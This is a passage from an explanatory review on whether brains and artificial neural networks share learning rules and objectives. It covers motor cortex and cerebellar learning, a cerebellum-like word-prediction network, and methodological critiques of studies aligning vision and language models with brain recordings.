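- when strong feedback about the cursor drove the neurons of a reward-trained network;
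- when the noise in an error-trained network varied along very few dimensions.

Portes and colleagues also assumed that only connections within the recorded area change. In a living animal, the connections that change could be in the areas that send input to the recorded area.

### Fitting rules to mice

Daie, Aitken and colleagues (2026), in *Functional reorganization of motor cortex connectivity during learning*, tested that assumption. Mice used the activity of a single neuron in motor cortex to move a water spout towards their mouths, and the team chose a new neuron each day. Within 40 trials the chosen neuron's response had grown 2.2-fold, while most of its neighbours changed little. In simulations, learning confined to local connections and learning confined to incoming ones both reproduced this pattern, so the team could not have distinguished the two by recording activity alone.

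The team therefore also measured connections. After each session they used light to stimulate 100 groups of ten neurons and recorded how the surrounding cells responded. In the simulations, neurons whose activity became more correlated also came to influence each other more, but only if the local connections had changed. The same relationship in the mice was weak (a correlation of 0.06 over 82,000 pairs), but it is evidence that learning had altered the local circuit.

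The experiment gives more evidence about where learning happens than about the learning rule. Both simulated circuits learned by a form of backpropagation, so comparing them did not test one rule against another. The changes were concentrated in neurons active before each trial began. Daie and colleagues suggest that the brain may target these cells because they strongly affect what follows, or that something else, such as a neuromodulator that reaches only them, may make them easier to change.

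Geadah and Pillow (2025), in *Inferring learning rules during de novo task learning*, did fit a rule to animals, but to their choices instead of their neurons. They used records of 31 mice that learned from scratch to turn a wheel according to which side of a screen showed a pattern. The model gives each influence on the choice, such as the contrast on the left, a weight w, and updates it after each trial:

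Δw = α · (R − β) · (1 − p) · s · x,

where x is the strength of the influence, p the probability of the choice the mouse made, s is +1 for a choice to the right and −1 for one to the left, R is the reward and β a baseline. The full model adds gradual forgetting and random drift.

With a baseline β of 0.5, an unrewarded choice gives R − β = −0.5, and the mouse becomes less likely to repeat it, as in textbook rules. The fitted baselines were mostly negative. With a baseline of −0.5, an unrewarded choice gives +0.5, so the mouse becomes more likely to repeat its mistake. Consistent with this, mice did worse than expected on trials after an error. Most mice also learned one side faster than the other. The rule predicted choices better than a standard temporal-difference model did, even though dopamine signals resemble the temporal-difference error. However, w describes behaviour rather than synapses,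 and many synaptic rules could produce the same changes in choice.

### Does the kind of training matter?

A more common approach is to train networks in different ways and see which ends up most like an adult brain. This has worked better for objectives than for rules. *Contrastive* objectives need no labels. *Mouse visual cortex as a limited resource system* explains that they train a network to respond more similarly to two altered versions of one picture than to other pictures. In 2021, Zhuang and others compared such networks with recordings from monkeys. According to *A self-supervised domain-general learning framework for human ventral stream representation*, contrastive networks predicted the activity of single neurons in V1, V4 and IT as well as networks trained with labels. Autoencoders and networks that predicted the next video frame did worse.

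Networks trained without labels match the neural recordings as well as networks trained with them. This removes one objection to these networks as models of the brain, which is that no animal learns from millions of labels. But because the two kinds of network match equally well, the recordings cannot show which training objective is closer to the brain's. All of these networks also learned by backpropagation, so comparing them provides no evidence about the brain's learning rule.

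In *Untrained CNNs Exceed Backpropagation in V1 Alignment at High Evaluation Resolution*, Leutenegger (2026) trained four copies of a small convolutional network on 8,000 tiny photographs, each with a different learning rule: backpropagation, feedback alignment, predictive coding, or spike-timing-dependent plasticity, in which a connection strengthens or weakens according to which of two cells fires first. Leutenegger then used representational similarity analysis to compare these networks, and an untrained copy with random weights, with brain scans of three people who had seen 720 pictures.

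| Training | Correct labels | RSA with V1 | RSA with LOC |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.0% | 0.053 | −0.003 |
| Spike timing | 57.4% | 0.027 | 0.004 |
| Backpropagation | 75.0% | 0.022 | 0.008 |
| Predictive coding | 56.7% | 0.012 | 0.004 |
| Feedback alignment | 38.8% | 0.009 | 0.004 |

All the scores are low, but the noise ceiling is also low, with a lower estimate of 0.051 for V1. In V1, the untrained network scored higher than every trained one, so architecture seemed to matter more there than any learning rule. In LOC, three of the four trained networks scored higher than the untrained one (feedback alignment was borderline), but no trained network was reliably better than another.

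### How the untrained network lost its lead

Two follow-ups by the same researcher overturned the V1 result. In August, *Evaluation Resolution Confounds Learning-Rule Comparisons in Model–Brain RSA of Early Visual Cortex* (Leutenegger, 2026) showed that the result depended on picture size. The networks had been trained on pictures 32 pixels wide but tested on pictures 224 pixels wide. At 32 pixels, the gap between the untrained network and the one trained by backpropagation fell from 0.030 to −0.001. Each picture's average brightness alone scored 0.054 against V1, as much as the untrained network.

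In November, *Whether untrained networks beat trained ones at V1* (Leutenegger, 2026) traced the untrained networks' lead to whether the average response is subtracted from the data. Suppose two pictures evoke the responses (4, −2, −2) and (2, 2, −4) in three voxels, the small volumes that a scanner measures. The correlation between them is 0.5, so they look fairly similar. Subtracting their average, (3, 0, −3), leaves (1, −2, 1) and (−1, 2, −1), whose correlation is −1. If the researcher doesn't subtract the average, the distances between responses mostly reflect how strongly each picture drives V1 overall, and the untrained network's distances reflected overall strength even more than the trained network's did.

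Leutenegger repeated the V1 comparison in 28 distinct ways. The untrained network was reliably ahead in five, the trained one in nine, and neither in the other 14. In a second dataset of eight people, prepared in its standard way, none of the 28 comparisons favoured the untrained network. Leutenegger predicted that the untrained network would lead again there if the shared response was not removed, and it did in all eight people. With linear predictivity, the network trained by backpropagation was ahead in both datasets.

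That last result also does not show that the brain learns by backpropagation. In the first dataset, the network trained with backpropagation also predicted V1 better than those trained with the other three rules, but it was by far the most accurate network. Separating the effect of the rule from that of how much the network had learned would require comparing the rules at equal accuracy. A simple set of brightness and contrast measurements predicted V1 better than any of the networks.

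### What an untrained baseline shows

An untrained network's score reflects the pictures and the fitting procedure as well as the architecture. If an untrained network scores 0.40 and a trained copy 0.50, the architecture does not necessarily account for 80% of the match. The brightness result shows that the pictures and fitting procedure can account for the entire untrained score. Measuring how much the architecture adds requires a baseline without any network, such as brightness.

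The starting weights also matter. In the April study, the networks trained by feedback alignment and spike timing started from weights about 2.4 times as widely spread as the untrained network's, so the untrained network was a proper control only for the other two trained networks. Its best match to V1, with a score of 0.102, was a late, fully connected layer rather than its first layer, and a late layer of that kind is an implausible model of V1.

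The contributions of architecture and training also don't simply add up, because an architecture may score poorly with random weights and still be the reason that training works. When an untrained baseline scores as high as the trained network, though, the score is no evidence about learning. The LOC result in the small network doesn't have this problem, since backpropagation scored higher than no training in all 36 versions of the analysis, and reliably so in 20. But of six larger networks trained on ImageNet, none had a reliable advantage in all four of the analyses that Leutenegger checked most closely.

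### Face units, with and without labels

The same caution applies to Ohmae and Ohmae's claim that AlexNet, unlike the autoencoder, had no units specific to human faces. Their figure comes from *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization*, a 2015 paper by Jason Yosinski and others on a network very like AlexNet. The paper describes a unit in the fifth convolutional layer that responds to the faces of both people and animals. ImageNet had no category for faces, but many of its pictures contained them, and the supervised network learned to detect them without face labels. So the claim is true only in the narrow sense that the unit also responded to animal faces.

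The autoencoder differed from AlexNet in its training images as well as its objective, because it learned from frames of YouTube videos, where people are common. A later paper, *Contrastive learning explains the emergence and function of visual category-selective regions*, reports that networks trained without labels develop units selective for categories such as faces, and that disabling different sets of these units causes different deficits. The units' activity predicted responses in the brain's face-selective regions better than a network trained only on faces did. These results support half of the Ohmaes' point by showing that face units can form without labels, but they do not show that labels prevent them from forming.

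In 2021 Seungdae Baek and others found face-selective units in a version of AlexNet with random weights, so training may not be needed to produce them. A researcher who counts face units in a trained network therefore learns little about its objective without also counting them in an untrained copy.

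## The cerebellum: a model matched on all three parts

The cerebellum is a good place to compare architecture, signals and learning together because anatomists have traced a separate pathway that seems to carry its error signal, and physiologists have studied that pathway for half a century. In the cortex, researchers still have to guess where the error signal comes from. Ohmae and Ohmae built an artificial cerebellum that learns to predict the next word of a sentence. In *Brain-AI convergence* (2026), they describe it as the first brain-imitating circuit to match the brain on all three parts while reproducing a sophisticated human ability.

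### The circuit, cell by cell

Signals enter the cerebellum through mossy fibres, which carry information about the senses, movements and their context. Mossy fibres excite granule cells, which are tiny and far outnumber every other type of neuron in the brain. A granule cell receives only about four inputs. Its output fibre, called a parallel fibre, runs past many Purkinje cells and excites them. One Purkinje cell receives about 170,000 parallel fibres.

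Purkinje cells are the only output of the cerebellum's folded outer layer. They inhibit the neurons of the cerebellar nuclei, which send the circuit's results to the rest of the brain. Mossy fibres also excite the nuclei directly, as *Cerebellar learning using perturbations* describes, so a nuclear cell combines a raw and a processed version of the same input.

The error signal is thought to arrive separately, through climbing fibres from the inferior olive, a cluster of neurons in the brainstem. Each Purkinje cell receives just one climbing fibre, which winds around its dendrites and triggers a large electrical response called a complex spike.

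Two other connections matter for the comparison with AI. Parallel fibres also excite small interneurons that inhibit Purkinje cells, so a granule cell can lower a Purkinje cell's activity as well as raise it. Some nuclear cells send fibres back to the granule cells, which makes the circuit recurrent. Most traditional models leave this loop out.

### The learning rule of Marr, Albus and Ito

David Marr, who later devised the three levels of explanation, proposed in 1969 that climbing fibres teach Purkinje cells. James Albus published a similar theory in 1971, and Masao Ito developed the idea further. Porrill and Dean (2008), in *Silent Synapses, LTP, and the Indirect Parallel-Fibre Pathway*, analysed a widely used modern version, which in simplified form is

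z = Σ_i w_i · p_i  and  Δw_i = −β · e · p_i,

where z is the Purkinje cell's output, p_i is the activity of parallel fibre i, β is the learning rate, and e is the error that the climbing fibre reports, meaning the actual output minus the desired one. All activities are measured relative to a resting rate, so they can be negative.

Suppose two parallel fibres have weights of 0.5, only the first is active (p = 1), and the output should be 0.2. The cell produces 0.5, so the error e is 0.3. With β = 0.5, the first weight falls to 0.35 and the second stays at 0.5 because its fibre was inactive.

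This is gradient descent for a single layer of weights, so the problems that make backpropagation biologically awkward don't arise.

The rule also explains why many of a Purkinje cell's 170,000 input synapses produce no detectable response in experiments. If fibre i carries the useful signal with strength α_i and random noise with variance σ_i², the weights settle in proportion to α_i/σ_i². A fibre that carries nothing relevant therefore ends up with a weight of zero, and most of the inputs must be irrelevant to any one task. Porrill and Dean point out that learning must then often strengthen silent synapses instead of weakening active ones, and that lowering the cell's activity requires the inhibitory route through interneurons.

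### Is the climbing fibre a teacher?

The standard experiment is eyeblink conditioning. An animal sees a light, and shortly afterwards a puff of air hits its eye. The puff activates climbing fibres, which weaken the parallel-fibre synapses that were active just before. The next time the light comes on, the Purkinje cells fire less, which frees the nuclear cells from inhibition, and the eye closes before the puff.

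*Climbing fibers provide essential instructive signals for associative learning* (Silva, Ramírez-Buriticá and colleagues, 2024) tested which cell types this learning needs by altering them individually in mice. Stimulating either climbing fibres or Purkinje cells could produce learning under some conditions, but even a slight reduction in climbing-fibre signalling completely blocked learning from natural stimuli. This is strong evidence that climbing fibres are necessary, although it does not establish what their signal means.

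Other recordings don't fit the idea that complex spikes signal only movement errors. *Prediction signals in the cerebellum* (Hull, 2020) reviews a 2015 experiment in which Shogo Ohmae and Javier Medina recorded from mice during eyeblink conditioning. Complex spikes were more likely after an unexpected puff than after an expected one, even when the mouse had failed to close its eye in time. The movement error was the same in both cases, so the difference must come from the prediction. The fibres also began to respond to the light, and complex spikes became rarer than usual when an expected puff did not come. Dopamine neurons show the same pattern with rewards.

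In two later studies, mice trained to earn rewards showed complex spikes after events and correct movements that predicted a reward. Under the classical rule, these spikes would weaken the synapses that contributed to a successful movement. Hull suggests that they may instead help the animal link an even earlier cue to the reward. Complex spikes also increased when an expected reward did not arrive, whereas Ohmae and Medina saw them decrease when an expected puff did not arrive. A signal that increases in both cases can indicate that an outcome was unexpected, but not whether it was better or worse than predicted.

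Even a clear error signal does not always change synapses. *Gating of neural error signals during motor learning* reports that the state of the cerebellar circuit can determine whether climbing-fibre activity changes them at all. A complete learning rule would therefore need at least one more term than the equation above.

### Predicting the next sensation

Feedback from the senses arrives too late to guide a fast movement. In Ito's internal-model theory, the cerebellum predicts the sensory results of a motor command so that the brain can correct the movement before real feedback arrives. Researchers have since extended the theory to events without movement, in which the cerebellum predicts upcoming sensory input from current input. On this view, next-word prediction is another case, in which the cerebellum models sentences instead of the body.

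Evidence that the cerebellum predicts words is mixed. In 2012 Lesage and others reported that magnetic stimulation of the cerebellum disrupted prediction during language comprehension. In *No Evidence for Semantic Prediction Deficits in Individuals With Cerebellar Degeneration*, King, Bruinsma and Ivry (2024) measured how quickly 14 people with cerebellar degeneration judged sentences whose words were more or less predictable, and found no loss of sensitivity to predictability.

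Ohmae and Ohmae have a possible answer. They think the cerebellum matters most while a child is learning language. Consistent with this, damage to the right cerebellum causes more severe and lasting language problems in children than in adults. But because their view is mainly about childhood, studies of adults cannot easily refute it.

### A cerebellum that predicts words

Ohmae and Ohmae (2024), in *Emergence of syntax and word prediction in an artificial neural circuit*, built a network with three layers, which stand for granule cells, Purkinje cells and nuclear cells. It reads a sentence one word at a time. The input layer has one unit for each of the 3,000 commonest words in the training text, plus one for all other words. The middle layer has 192 Purkinje units, and the output layer again has one unit per word. At each word,

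h(t) = f(W · x(t) + R · r(t−1) + b)  and  p(t) = softmax(U · h(t) + c),

where x(t) marks the current word, h(t) is the activity of the Purkinje units, r(t−1) is their previous activity as it returns through the feedback loop, and p(t) gives the probability of each possible next word. W, R and U are weights, b and c are constants, and f is a simple function that shrinks negative values.

The loop runs from the Purkinje units through a separate set of nuclear units to 192 extra granule units. The nuclear and granule units on this route pass the activity along without learning. The loop therefore feeds back the state of the middle layer rather than the predicted word. Ohmae and Ohmae assume that Purkinje activity lasts until the next word arrives, about 300 milliseconds later. Recordings from real Purkinje cells show predictive activity that lasts more than 500 milliseconds.

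The researchers trained 20 copies of the network on sentences from a collection of 88,711, taken from novels such as *Moby-Dick* and other English texts. The networks first learned to guess the most common words regardless of what came before, which put the right word among their top five guesses about 17% of the time. With more training, this rate rose to about 38%. For nouns that followed a verb, the rate was 22.9%, and it fell to 2.1% when the researchers blocked the feedback loop. Without the loop, a network gave the same prediction after every "the".

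More surprisingly, the Purkinje units carried information about each word's grammatical role, although nobody had trained the network on grammar. The researchers fed in 190 fairly simple sentences, recorded the 192 Purkinje activities after each word, and trained a separate classifier to tell from these whether the word belonged to the subject, the verb or the object. It was right about 96% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and could even tell a "the" in a subject from a "the" in an object. The input units carried no such information, the output units carried less, and blocking the loop sharply reduced the separation of subjects from objects.

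In simple English sentences, though, the subject comes before the verb and the object after it, so a network that tracked only whether a verb had appeared would do well on this test. Sentences that put the object first, such as "Which boat did the man sail?", would be harder to classify by position. An untrained copy with a working loop would also be a useful control, because random feedback weights can preserve some trace of earlier words.

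### Does the architecture match?

The network's three layers, loop and learning sites all have counterparts in the cerebellum. But the original network differs from the anatomy in several ways, and Ohmae and Ohmae built further versions to test whether these differences matter. The table gives the median results.

| Version | Networks | Right word in top five | Subject, verb and object separated |
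|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 20 | 38.3% | 96.1%, 96.0%, 95.8% |
| Feedback squeezed through 48 nuclear units, with learning in the loop | 4 | 36.5% | 93.4%, 95.1%, 95.0% |
| Purkinje units can only inhibit | 8 | 36.8% | 94.8%, 96.2%, 95.5% |
| Separate excitatory and inhibitory routes to Purkinje units | 4 | 37.0% | 94.5%, 96.6%, 95.5% |
| Ten modules with 16 output units each | 10 | 26.4% | 94.9%, 93.8%, 92.6% |

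The last version corrects the largest mismatch with the real cerebellum, where Purkinje cells outnumber the nuclear cells they connect to. The original network has 192 Purkinje units and about 3,000 output units. Each module can predict only one word at a time, so the researchers counted the predictions of the five best modules.

Ohmae and Ohmae read the similar scores as a sign that the result is robust. The scores also mean that the result does not depend on most of the features that make the network cerebellar. In a later paper, Ohmae and Ohmae liken the network to an Elman network, a simple recurrent design. In 1990, Jeffrey Elman showed that such a network, trained to predict the next word, develops middle-layer activity that groups words into nouns and verbs. The emergence of grammatical information therefore shows that a cerebellum-like circuit could learn it, but many circuits with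 a loop would be expected to learn it too.

None of the versions appears to include the direct route from mossy fibres to the nuclei. In the original network, the output units receive input only from the Purkinje units. Adding the direct route would let the current word influence the prediction without passing through the Purkinje layer, which might change what that layer has to represent.

### Do the signals match?

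The network receives words in sequence, as a listener does, but its code for each word is less realistic. It represents each word by activating one of 3,000 units, an extreme form of sparse coding, in which few cells are active at a time. Marr and Albus expected granule cells to use a sparse code, but Hull describes recent recordings in which many were active together during complex behaviour.

Giving each word its own unit makes "boat" no more similar to "ship" than to "the". This is useful because any grammatical information in the Purkinje layer must then come from learning. Real granule cells probably receive richer input, since some of it comes from a cortex that already represents meaning. If the codes for related words overlapped, learning about "boat" would also carry over immediately to "ship".

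It is not known whether the mapping matches. The study did not compare the network's word-by-word predictions with people's, or its units with recordings from a cerebellum. It directly compared only synaptic strengths with biological measurements. The version with separate excitatory and inhibitory routes developed many synapses with a strength of zero, as real Purkinje cells have. But Porrill and Dean had derived silent synapses from the need to suppress noise, and others from the need to store as many patterns as possible, so the match is not specific to a circuit that predicts words.

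*Voxelwise Encoding Models Show That Cerebellar Language Representations Are Highly Conceptual* used features from language models to predict recorded activity in the human cerebellum. Researchers could use the same recordings to test whether the Purkinje units' activity, added as another set of features, predicts better than the activity of an ordinary Elman network of the same size. The Ohmae Lab's website describes plans for large-scale recordings in animals during tasks that involve aspects of language.

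### Does the learning match?

The objective fits the internal-model theory, since the network learns to reduce the error in its prediction of the next input. The learning rule fits less well. Ohmae and Ohmae used gradient descent, which for Purkinje unit j requires the error signal

Σ_k U_kj · (t_k − p_k),

where t_k is 1 for the word that actually came next and 0 for every other word. This is the sum that backpropagation sends to a hidden unit.

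Suppose the network gives "boat" a probability of 0.3 and "car" 0.7, and the next word is "boat". The errors are 0.7 and −0.7. A Purkinje unit with output weights of 2 to "boat" and −1 to "car" should receive an error signal of 2 · 0.7 + (−1) · (−0.7) = 2.1. If its weights were −1 and 2, it should receive −2.1. The climbing fibre's signal would therefore need to depend on the strength of the synapses its Purkinje cell makes on nuclear cells, which is the weight transport problem again.

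The classical theory avoids this problem by treating the Purkinje cell as the output of the circuit, with its own error. Ohmae and Ohmae moved the Purkinje cells to the middle layer so that useful features could form there, which made the grammatical result possible but gave up the simplicity of cerebellar learning. They justify gradient descent by citing proposals such as *Cerebellar learning using perturbations*, in which the effects of small disturbances show which way to change a synapse. Their software calculates the gradient exactly, so it remains to be tested whether a network this size could learn words from such disturbances, or from a climbing-fibre signal sent through fixed random weights.

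The claim of a match on all three parts therefore holds for the main layers and the loop, the word-by-word input, and the use of prediction errors, but not for the code for words or the way errors reach the Purkinje cells.

### Supervised or unsupervised?

In 1999 Kenji Doya proposed an influential division of labour in which the cerebellum uses supervised learning, the cortex uses unsupervised learning, and the basal ganglia learn from reward. In supervised learning, a teacher supplies the correct output. On Doya's account, other brain regions supply the cerebellum's target, whereas the cortex learns by finding structure in its own input. Ohmae and Ohmae count both cerebellar and cortical learning as prediction-error learning. They argue that the cerebellum's target is the next sensory input, so it needs no teacher. In their 2025 preprint they call cerebellar learning "essentially unsupervised",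 and in the 2026 version they say, more cautiously, that it can be reformulated as unsupervised.

The update rule Δw_i = −β · e · p_i is the same whether the learning is called supervised or self-supervised. The error e may come from a human label, another brain region or the next word. AI researchers often call the last case self-supervised because it uses the method of supervised learning, but the targets are already in the data.

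What the cerebellum could learn depends on whether it uses supervised learning or learns by predicting its own input. Hull points out that supervised learning needs climbing fibres that can report every kind of mistake, which is practical only when the environment directly shows what the right action was. A circuit that predicts its own input can learn from everything that happens.

It also affects how alike the cerebellum and the cortex seem. They learn differently under Doya's labels but alike under the Ohmaes', where both also resemble a language model trained on next-word prediction. The resemblance to a language model is in the objective, and Ohmae and Ohmae acknowledge that the mechanism is well established only in the cerebellum, which has a dedicated pathway for errors.

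A third label, reinforcement learning, would change the learning rule. *A theory of cerebellar learning as spike-based reinforcement learning in continuous time* treats the cerebellum as learning from rewards and punishments, and the signals Ohmae and Medina recorded also resemble the error used in reinforcement learning. That error is a single number, so it would assign credit as poorly as the shared signal in a three-factor rule. Experimenters could test whether climbing fibres carry such a number by recording many of them while an animal experiences different surprises, such as an unexpected sound or touch. The pattern of activity across the fibres should change only in strength if they carry one shared number, but should depend on what the animal failed to predict if they carry separate errors.

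## Language models and the brain's language areas

The cerebellar word predictor had 192 middle units. Large language models are trained on the same objective but have millions or billions of weights. Since 2021 neuroscientists have compared these models with the cortex's language network, a group of frontal and temporal areas, mostly in the left hemisphere, that people need in order to understand language.

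A language model gives every possible next word a probability p. Its surprise at the word that actually follows is

surprise = −log₂ p,

measured in bits. If the model gives "monkeys" a probability of 0.82 and the word arrives, the surprise is 0.29 bits. For a word with a probability of 0.01 it is 6.6 bits. Training adjusts the weights to lower the average surprise over a large body of text.

### Which models predict the language network best?

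Schrimpf, Blank and colleagues (2021) tested 43 models in *The neural architecture of language*, from the simplest, tables of word vectors (fixed lists of numbers that stand for words), to the most complex, transformers. They gave each model the sentences that people had read or heard, and used linear predictivity to measure how well it predicted the language network's responses to held-out material. The best model across three datasets was GPT2-xl, the largest version of a transformer that OpenAI released in 2019.

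| Recording | Task | Noise ceiling | GPT2-xl, share of ceiling | Implied raw correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Functional MRI | Reading passages sentence by sentence | 0.32 | close to 100% | about 0.32 |
| Electrodes on the brain's surface | Reading sentences word by word | 0.17 | close to 100% | about 0.17 |
| Functional MRI | Listening to five-minute stories | 0.20 | 32% | about 0.06 |

The high percentages are shares of low ceilings. A correlation of 0.17 accounts for about 3% of the variance in a recording.

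Models that were better at predicting the next word also predicted brain activity better, with a correlation of 0.44 across models. Performance on a standard set of other language tasks, such as judging whether a sentence is grammatical, was not related to how well models predicted brain activity. Next-word accuracy also correlated with how well models predicted the time 180 people took to read each word (0.67). Schrimpf and colleagues concluded that the brain's language system is optimised for prediction in order to extract meaning.

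A correlation of 0.44 accounts for only about a fifth of the variation in the models' brain scores, and the relationship was not significant in the electrode data. The models also differed in size, design and training text, so the ranking cannot show that the objective caused the match.

### Looking for the forecast before the word

Goldstein, Zada and colleagues (2022), in *Shared computational principles for language processing in humans and deep language models*, looked for evidence that the brain predicts upcoming words. Nine epilepsy patients with electrodes inside the skull listened to a 30-minute podcast. The researchers represented each word by a vector of 50 numbers and used it to predict the activity at each electrode at many moments before and after the word began.

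In 160 electrodes, mostly in auditory, motor and language areas, the vectors predicted activity above chance up to 800 milliseconds before the word. When GPT-2 guessed the wrong word, earlier activity fitted the vector of the guessed word, and later activity fitted the vector of the word the speaker said. About 400 milliseconds after a word began, activity was higher for more surprising words.

Caucheteux, Gramfort and King (2023), in *Evidence of a predictive coding hierarchy in the human brain*, tested whether the brain predicts further ahead than the next word, using functional MRI scans of 304 people listening to short stories. Adding a model's representations of later words to its representation of the current one improved the prediction of brain activity. Higher language areas seemed to make more abstract predictions. On this account, the brain predicts over several timescales, while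 language models are optimised to predict nearby words.

### Can a system that predicts nothing pass the same test?

Correlations between neighbouring words could also explain why a word's vector predicts brain activity before the word is heard. When "Holmes" begins, the listener has just heard "Sherlock", so the vector for "Holmes" can predict the brain's response to "Sherlock". Suppose each word has a single number, neighbouring numbers correlate at 0.5, and the brain's response to a word correlates at 0.2 with that word's number. Even if the brain reacts only to what it has heard, its current activity will correlate with the next word's number at 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1.

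Schönmann, Szewczyk and colleagues (2026) tested this explanation in *Stimulus dependencies—rather than next-word prediction—can explain pre-onset brain encoding*. They first reproduced Goldstein's main effects in recordings of the brain's magnetic fields from three people, who had each listened to ten hours of Sherlock Holmes stories. They then ran the same analysis on the sound of the speech, which cannot predict upcoming words. A word's vector could still be used to estimate the sound that came before the word, and the estimates were better when the word was easy to guess. The same thing happened with the podcast from Goldstein's study.

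Two corrections failed to remove the effect. One dropped every pair of words that occurred more than once. The other subtracted from each vector the part that was linearly predictable from the previous word's vector. This made the vectors independent of their neighbours, but each vector still identified its word, so the fit could still capture which sounds tend to come before that word.

In a second dataset, 27 people listened to computer-generated speech. The advantage for easily guessed words was missing from both the sound and the brain recordings, as expected if the speech itself produces the effect.

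The objection plausibly applies to the other two findings too. GPT-2 computes its guess from the words the listener has just heard, so even a wrong guess carries information about those words. In the fMRI study, later words could also improve the fit by supplying information about earlier words that is missing from the model's representation of the current word.

Many experiments have found slower reading and altered brain responses when a word is hard to predict, although some researchers attribute these effects to the effort of fitting the word into the sentence. Schönmann and colleagues do not deny that the brain predicts, but they propose a stricter test, in which brain activity before a word must carry more information about it than the preceding speech does. Their recordings did not pass this test, but less noisy recordings from electrodes inside the skull might.

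### Useful features or a shared objective?

Antonello and Huth (2024), in *Predictive Coding or Just Feature Discovery?*, accept that representations that predict words better also predict brain activity better. They scanned five people, each of whom listened to about five hours of podcasts, and compared the scans with 97 representations from language models, translation models and simpler systems. The correlation between how well a representation predicted the next word and how well it predicted brain activity was 0.847.

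Antonello and Huth dispute why language models that are better at predicting the next word also predict brain activity better. To predict the next word, a network has to pick up parts of speech, topics and what pronouns refer to, and these features are useful for almost any language task. Antonello and Huth measured this general usefulness by how well each representation helped to reconstruct the others, and found that it also correlated strongly with brain prediction. So did usefulness for reconstructing one layer of an English-to-German translation network, which doesn't imply that people translate podcasts into German as they listen.

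Schrimpf and colleagues found that accuracy on other language tasks did not track brain scores, which partly answers Antonello and Huth. But both results can be right, because Antonello and Huth measured how much information representations share, not accuracy on particular tasks.

Antonello and Huth also compared layers within a language model. The last layers are the best at predicting the next word, but the middle layers predicted brain activity better in nearly every part of the cortex the researchers analysed. This counts against the idea that the scans mainly reflect a forecast of the next word. It is weaker evidence against the idea that the brain and the model share an objective, because next-word training shapes the middle layers too.

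A better-controlled experiment would train networks of the same design on the same text but with different objectives, then compare them with the brain. In 2021, Schrimpf and colleagues considered it too expensive to retrain many models this way.

### Test splits and untrained networks

The choice of held-out material can also inflate a score. Suppose the signal from one spot in the brain drifts upwards during a passage, from 1.0 to 1.1, 1.2 and 1.3 over four sentences. If the researcher holds out only the third sentence, averaging the signals for its two neighbours gives 1.2 without any information about the words. Holding out the whole passage prevents this.

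Ebrahim Feghhi and colleagues (2024), in *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?*, reanalysed the three datasets from Schrimpf's study. With randomly shuffled test items, a feature that recorded only closeness in time predicted brain responses better than the language models did. When the team instead held out continuous stretches of the passage-reading data, sentence length, sentence position and fixed word vectors accounted for most of what the trained models could predict. Context and sentence structure added a small amount.

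*Illusions of Alignment Between Large Language Models and Brains* (Hadidi et al., 2025) extended the criticism to more models and datasets. Simple variables such as position and word rate predicted brain activity about as well as trained language models did.

The same confounds change the interpretation of a surprising earlier result. Schrimpf and colleagues found that GPT2-xl with random weights still reached about 51% of the noise ceiling, averaged over the three datasets. Random word vectors of the same size reached less than 15%, so the number of units alone could not explain the result. Across models, scores before training correlated at 0.74 with scores after training. The team inferred that the transformer's architecture contributes to the match, and suggested that evolution may likewise give the cortex a structure that makes language easy to learn.

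Even an untrained transformer's activations contain information about its input. GPT-2 adds a vector for each word's position to the word's own vector, and attention then mixes the words. Two sentences that end at the same position therefore produce partly similar activations, even when all the weights are random. Feghhi's team found that untrained models explained nothing in the brain data beyond what sentence length and position explained, and Hadidi's team found that simple variables fully accounted for untrained models' scores.

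Schrimpf and colleagues found that few word sequences appeared in both the training and test material, and that representational similarity analysis, which needs no fitting, gave similar results. Neither check rules out length and position as explanations, because sentences alike in these respects can produce similar activity in both the network and the brain.

Training improved the scores most on the passage data. On the other two datasets, it did not always help, and it lowered some models' scores. Where training makes no difference, a high score is not evidence that the model and the brain share an objective.

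Goldstein's study provides some evidence that context matters beyond the identity of the word. GPT-2 gives "monkey" a different vector each time it occurs. When the team swapped these vectors between occurrences, for example between sentences 5 and 50, they predicted brain activity substantially less well. Averaging all of a word's vectors reduced the fit to that of fixed word vectors. Word identity cannot explain the worse predictions, but slow changes over the course of the story might, because swapping vectors also moves them to a different time.

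### Newer and larger models

GPT-2 is small by current standards, so researchers have asked whether larger models match the brain better. Zhuoqiao Hong and colleagues (2024), in *Scale matters*, found that models with billions of weights predicted brain activity in people listening to a 30-minute story better than models with millions. As models grew, the best-matching layer came relatively earlier. This fits Antonello and Huth's finding that the layers closest to the next-word prediction are not the most brain-like.

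*Temporal structure of natural language processing in the human brain* (2025) relates the order of a model's layers to the timing of brain activity. This correspondence would make sense for a recurrent circuit, because its loops can do the work of several layers. But the correspondence concerns the order of processing, and many systems that build up meaning in stages would show some version of it.

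*Do Language Models Align with Brains?* (Jia, 2026) reports the most negative recent result. Across three datasets, none of its 414 comparisons passed any of its four tests. The first test required a language model's features to predict held-out brain activity better than a baseline of nuisance variables and better than the best of a set of controls. The controls included random features of the same size and the model's own features shifted in time. The model's features beat the baseline in 196 comparisons, but in none did they beat both.

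Jia's test is hard to pass even for a good model. Jia lists eight types of control, and the best of eight equally good controls would score about 1.4 standard deviations above their average by luck if their errors were independent and normally distributed. One type only permutes the labels of the model's layers, so its features presumably still come from a language model. But controls without matching linguistic content, such as random or time-shifted features, were also among those that won most often, which supports the concern about confounds.

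Only 35 of the 414 comparisons had a raw correlation above zero. Other groups have predicted this kind of recording reliably, so Jia's procedure may have extracted little of the available signal. Jia checked that the procedure can detect word onsets, speech sounds and similarities between brain recordings, but those checks do not show that it would detect a real contribution from a language model. Jia limits the conclusion to the features analysed and does not rule out alignment between language models and brains.

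### Text at once, speech over time

Most of this evidence concerns internal activity, so it does not show whether the inputs, outputs or learning match. The inputs clearly differ, because a transformer receives a whole stretch of text at once, while a listener has to pick out the words from continuous sound. Ohmae and Ohmae do not consider the difference in timing fundamental, because recurrent versions of the transformer now perform comparably.

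The brain may also keep several recent inputs available at once. Gwilliams, Marantz and colleagues (2025), in *Hierarchical dynamic coding coordinates speech comprehension in the human brain*, recorded whole-brain activity while people listened to audiobooks. The pattern of activity representing each feature of speech changed over time, more slowly for abstract features than for sounds. Because different patterns then represent an older sound and a newer one, the brain can hold both without confusing them. This gives it a short history of the input, whereas GPT-2 can access up to 1,024 tokens.

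### Do people and GPT-2 make the same guesses?

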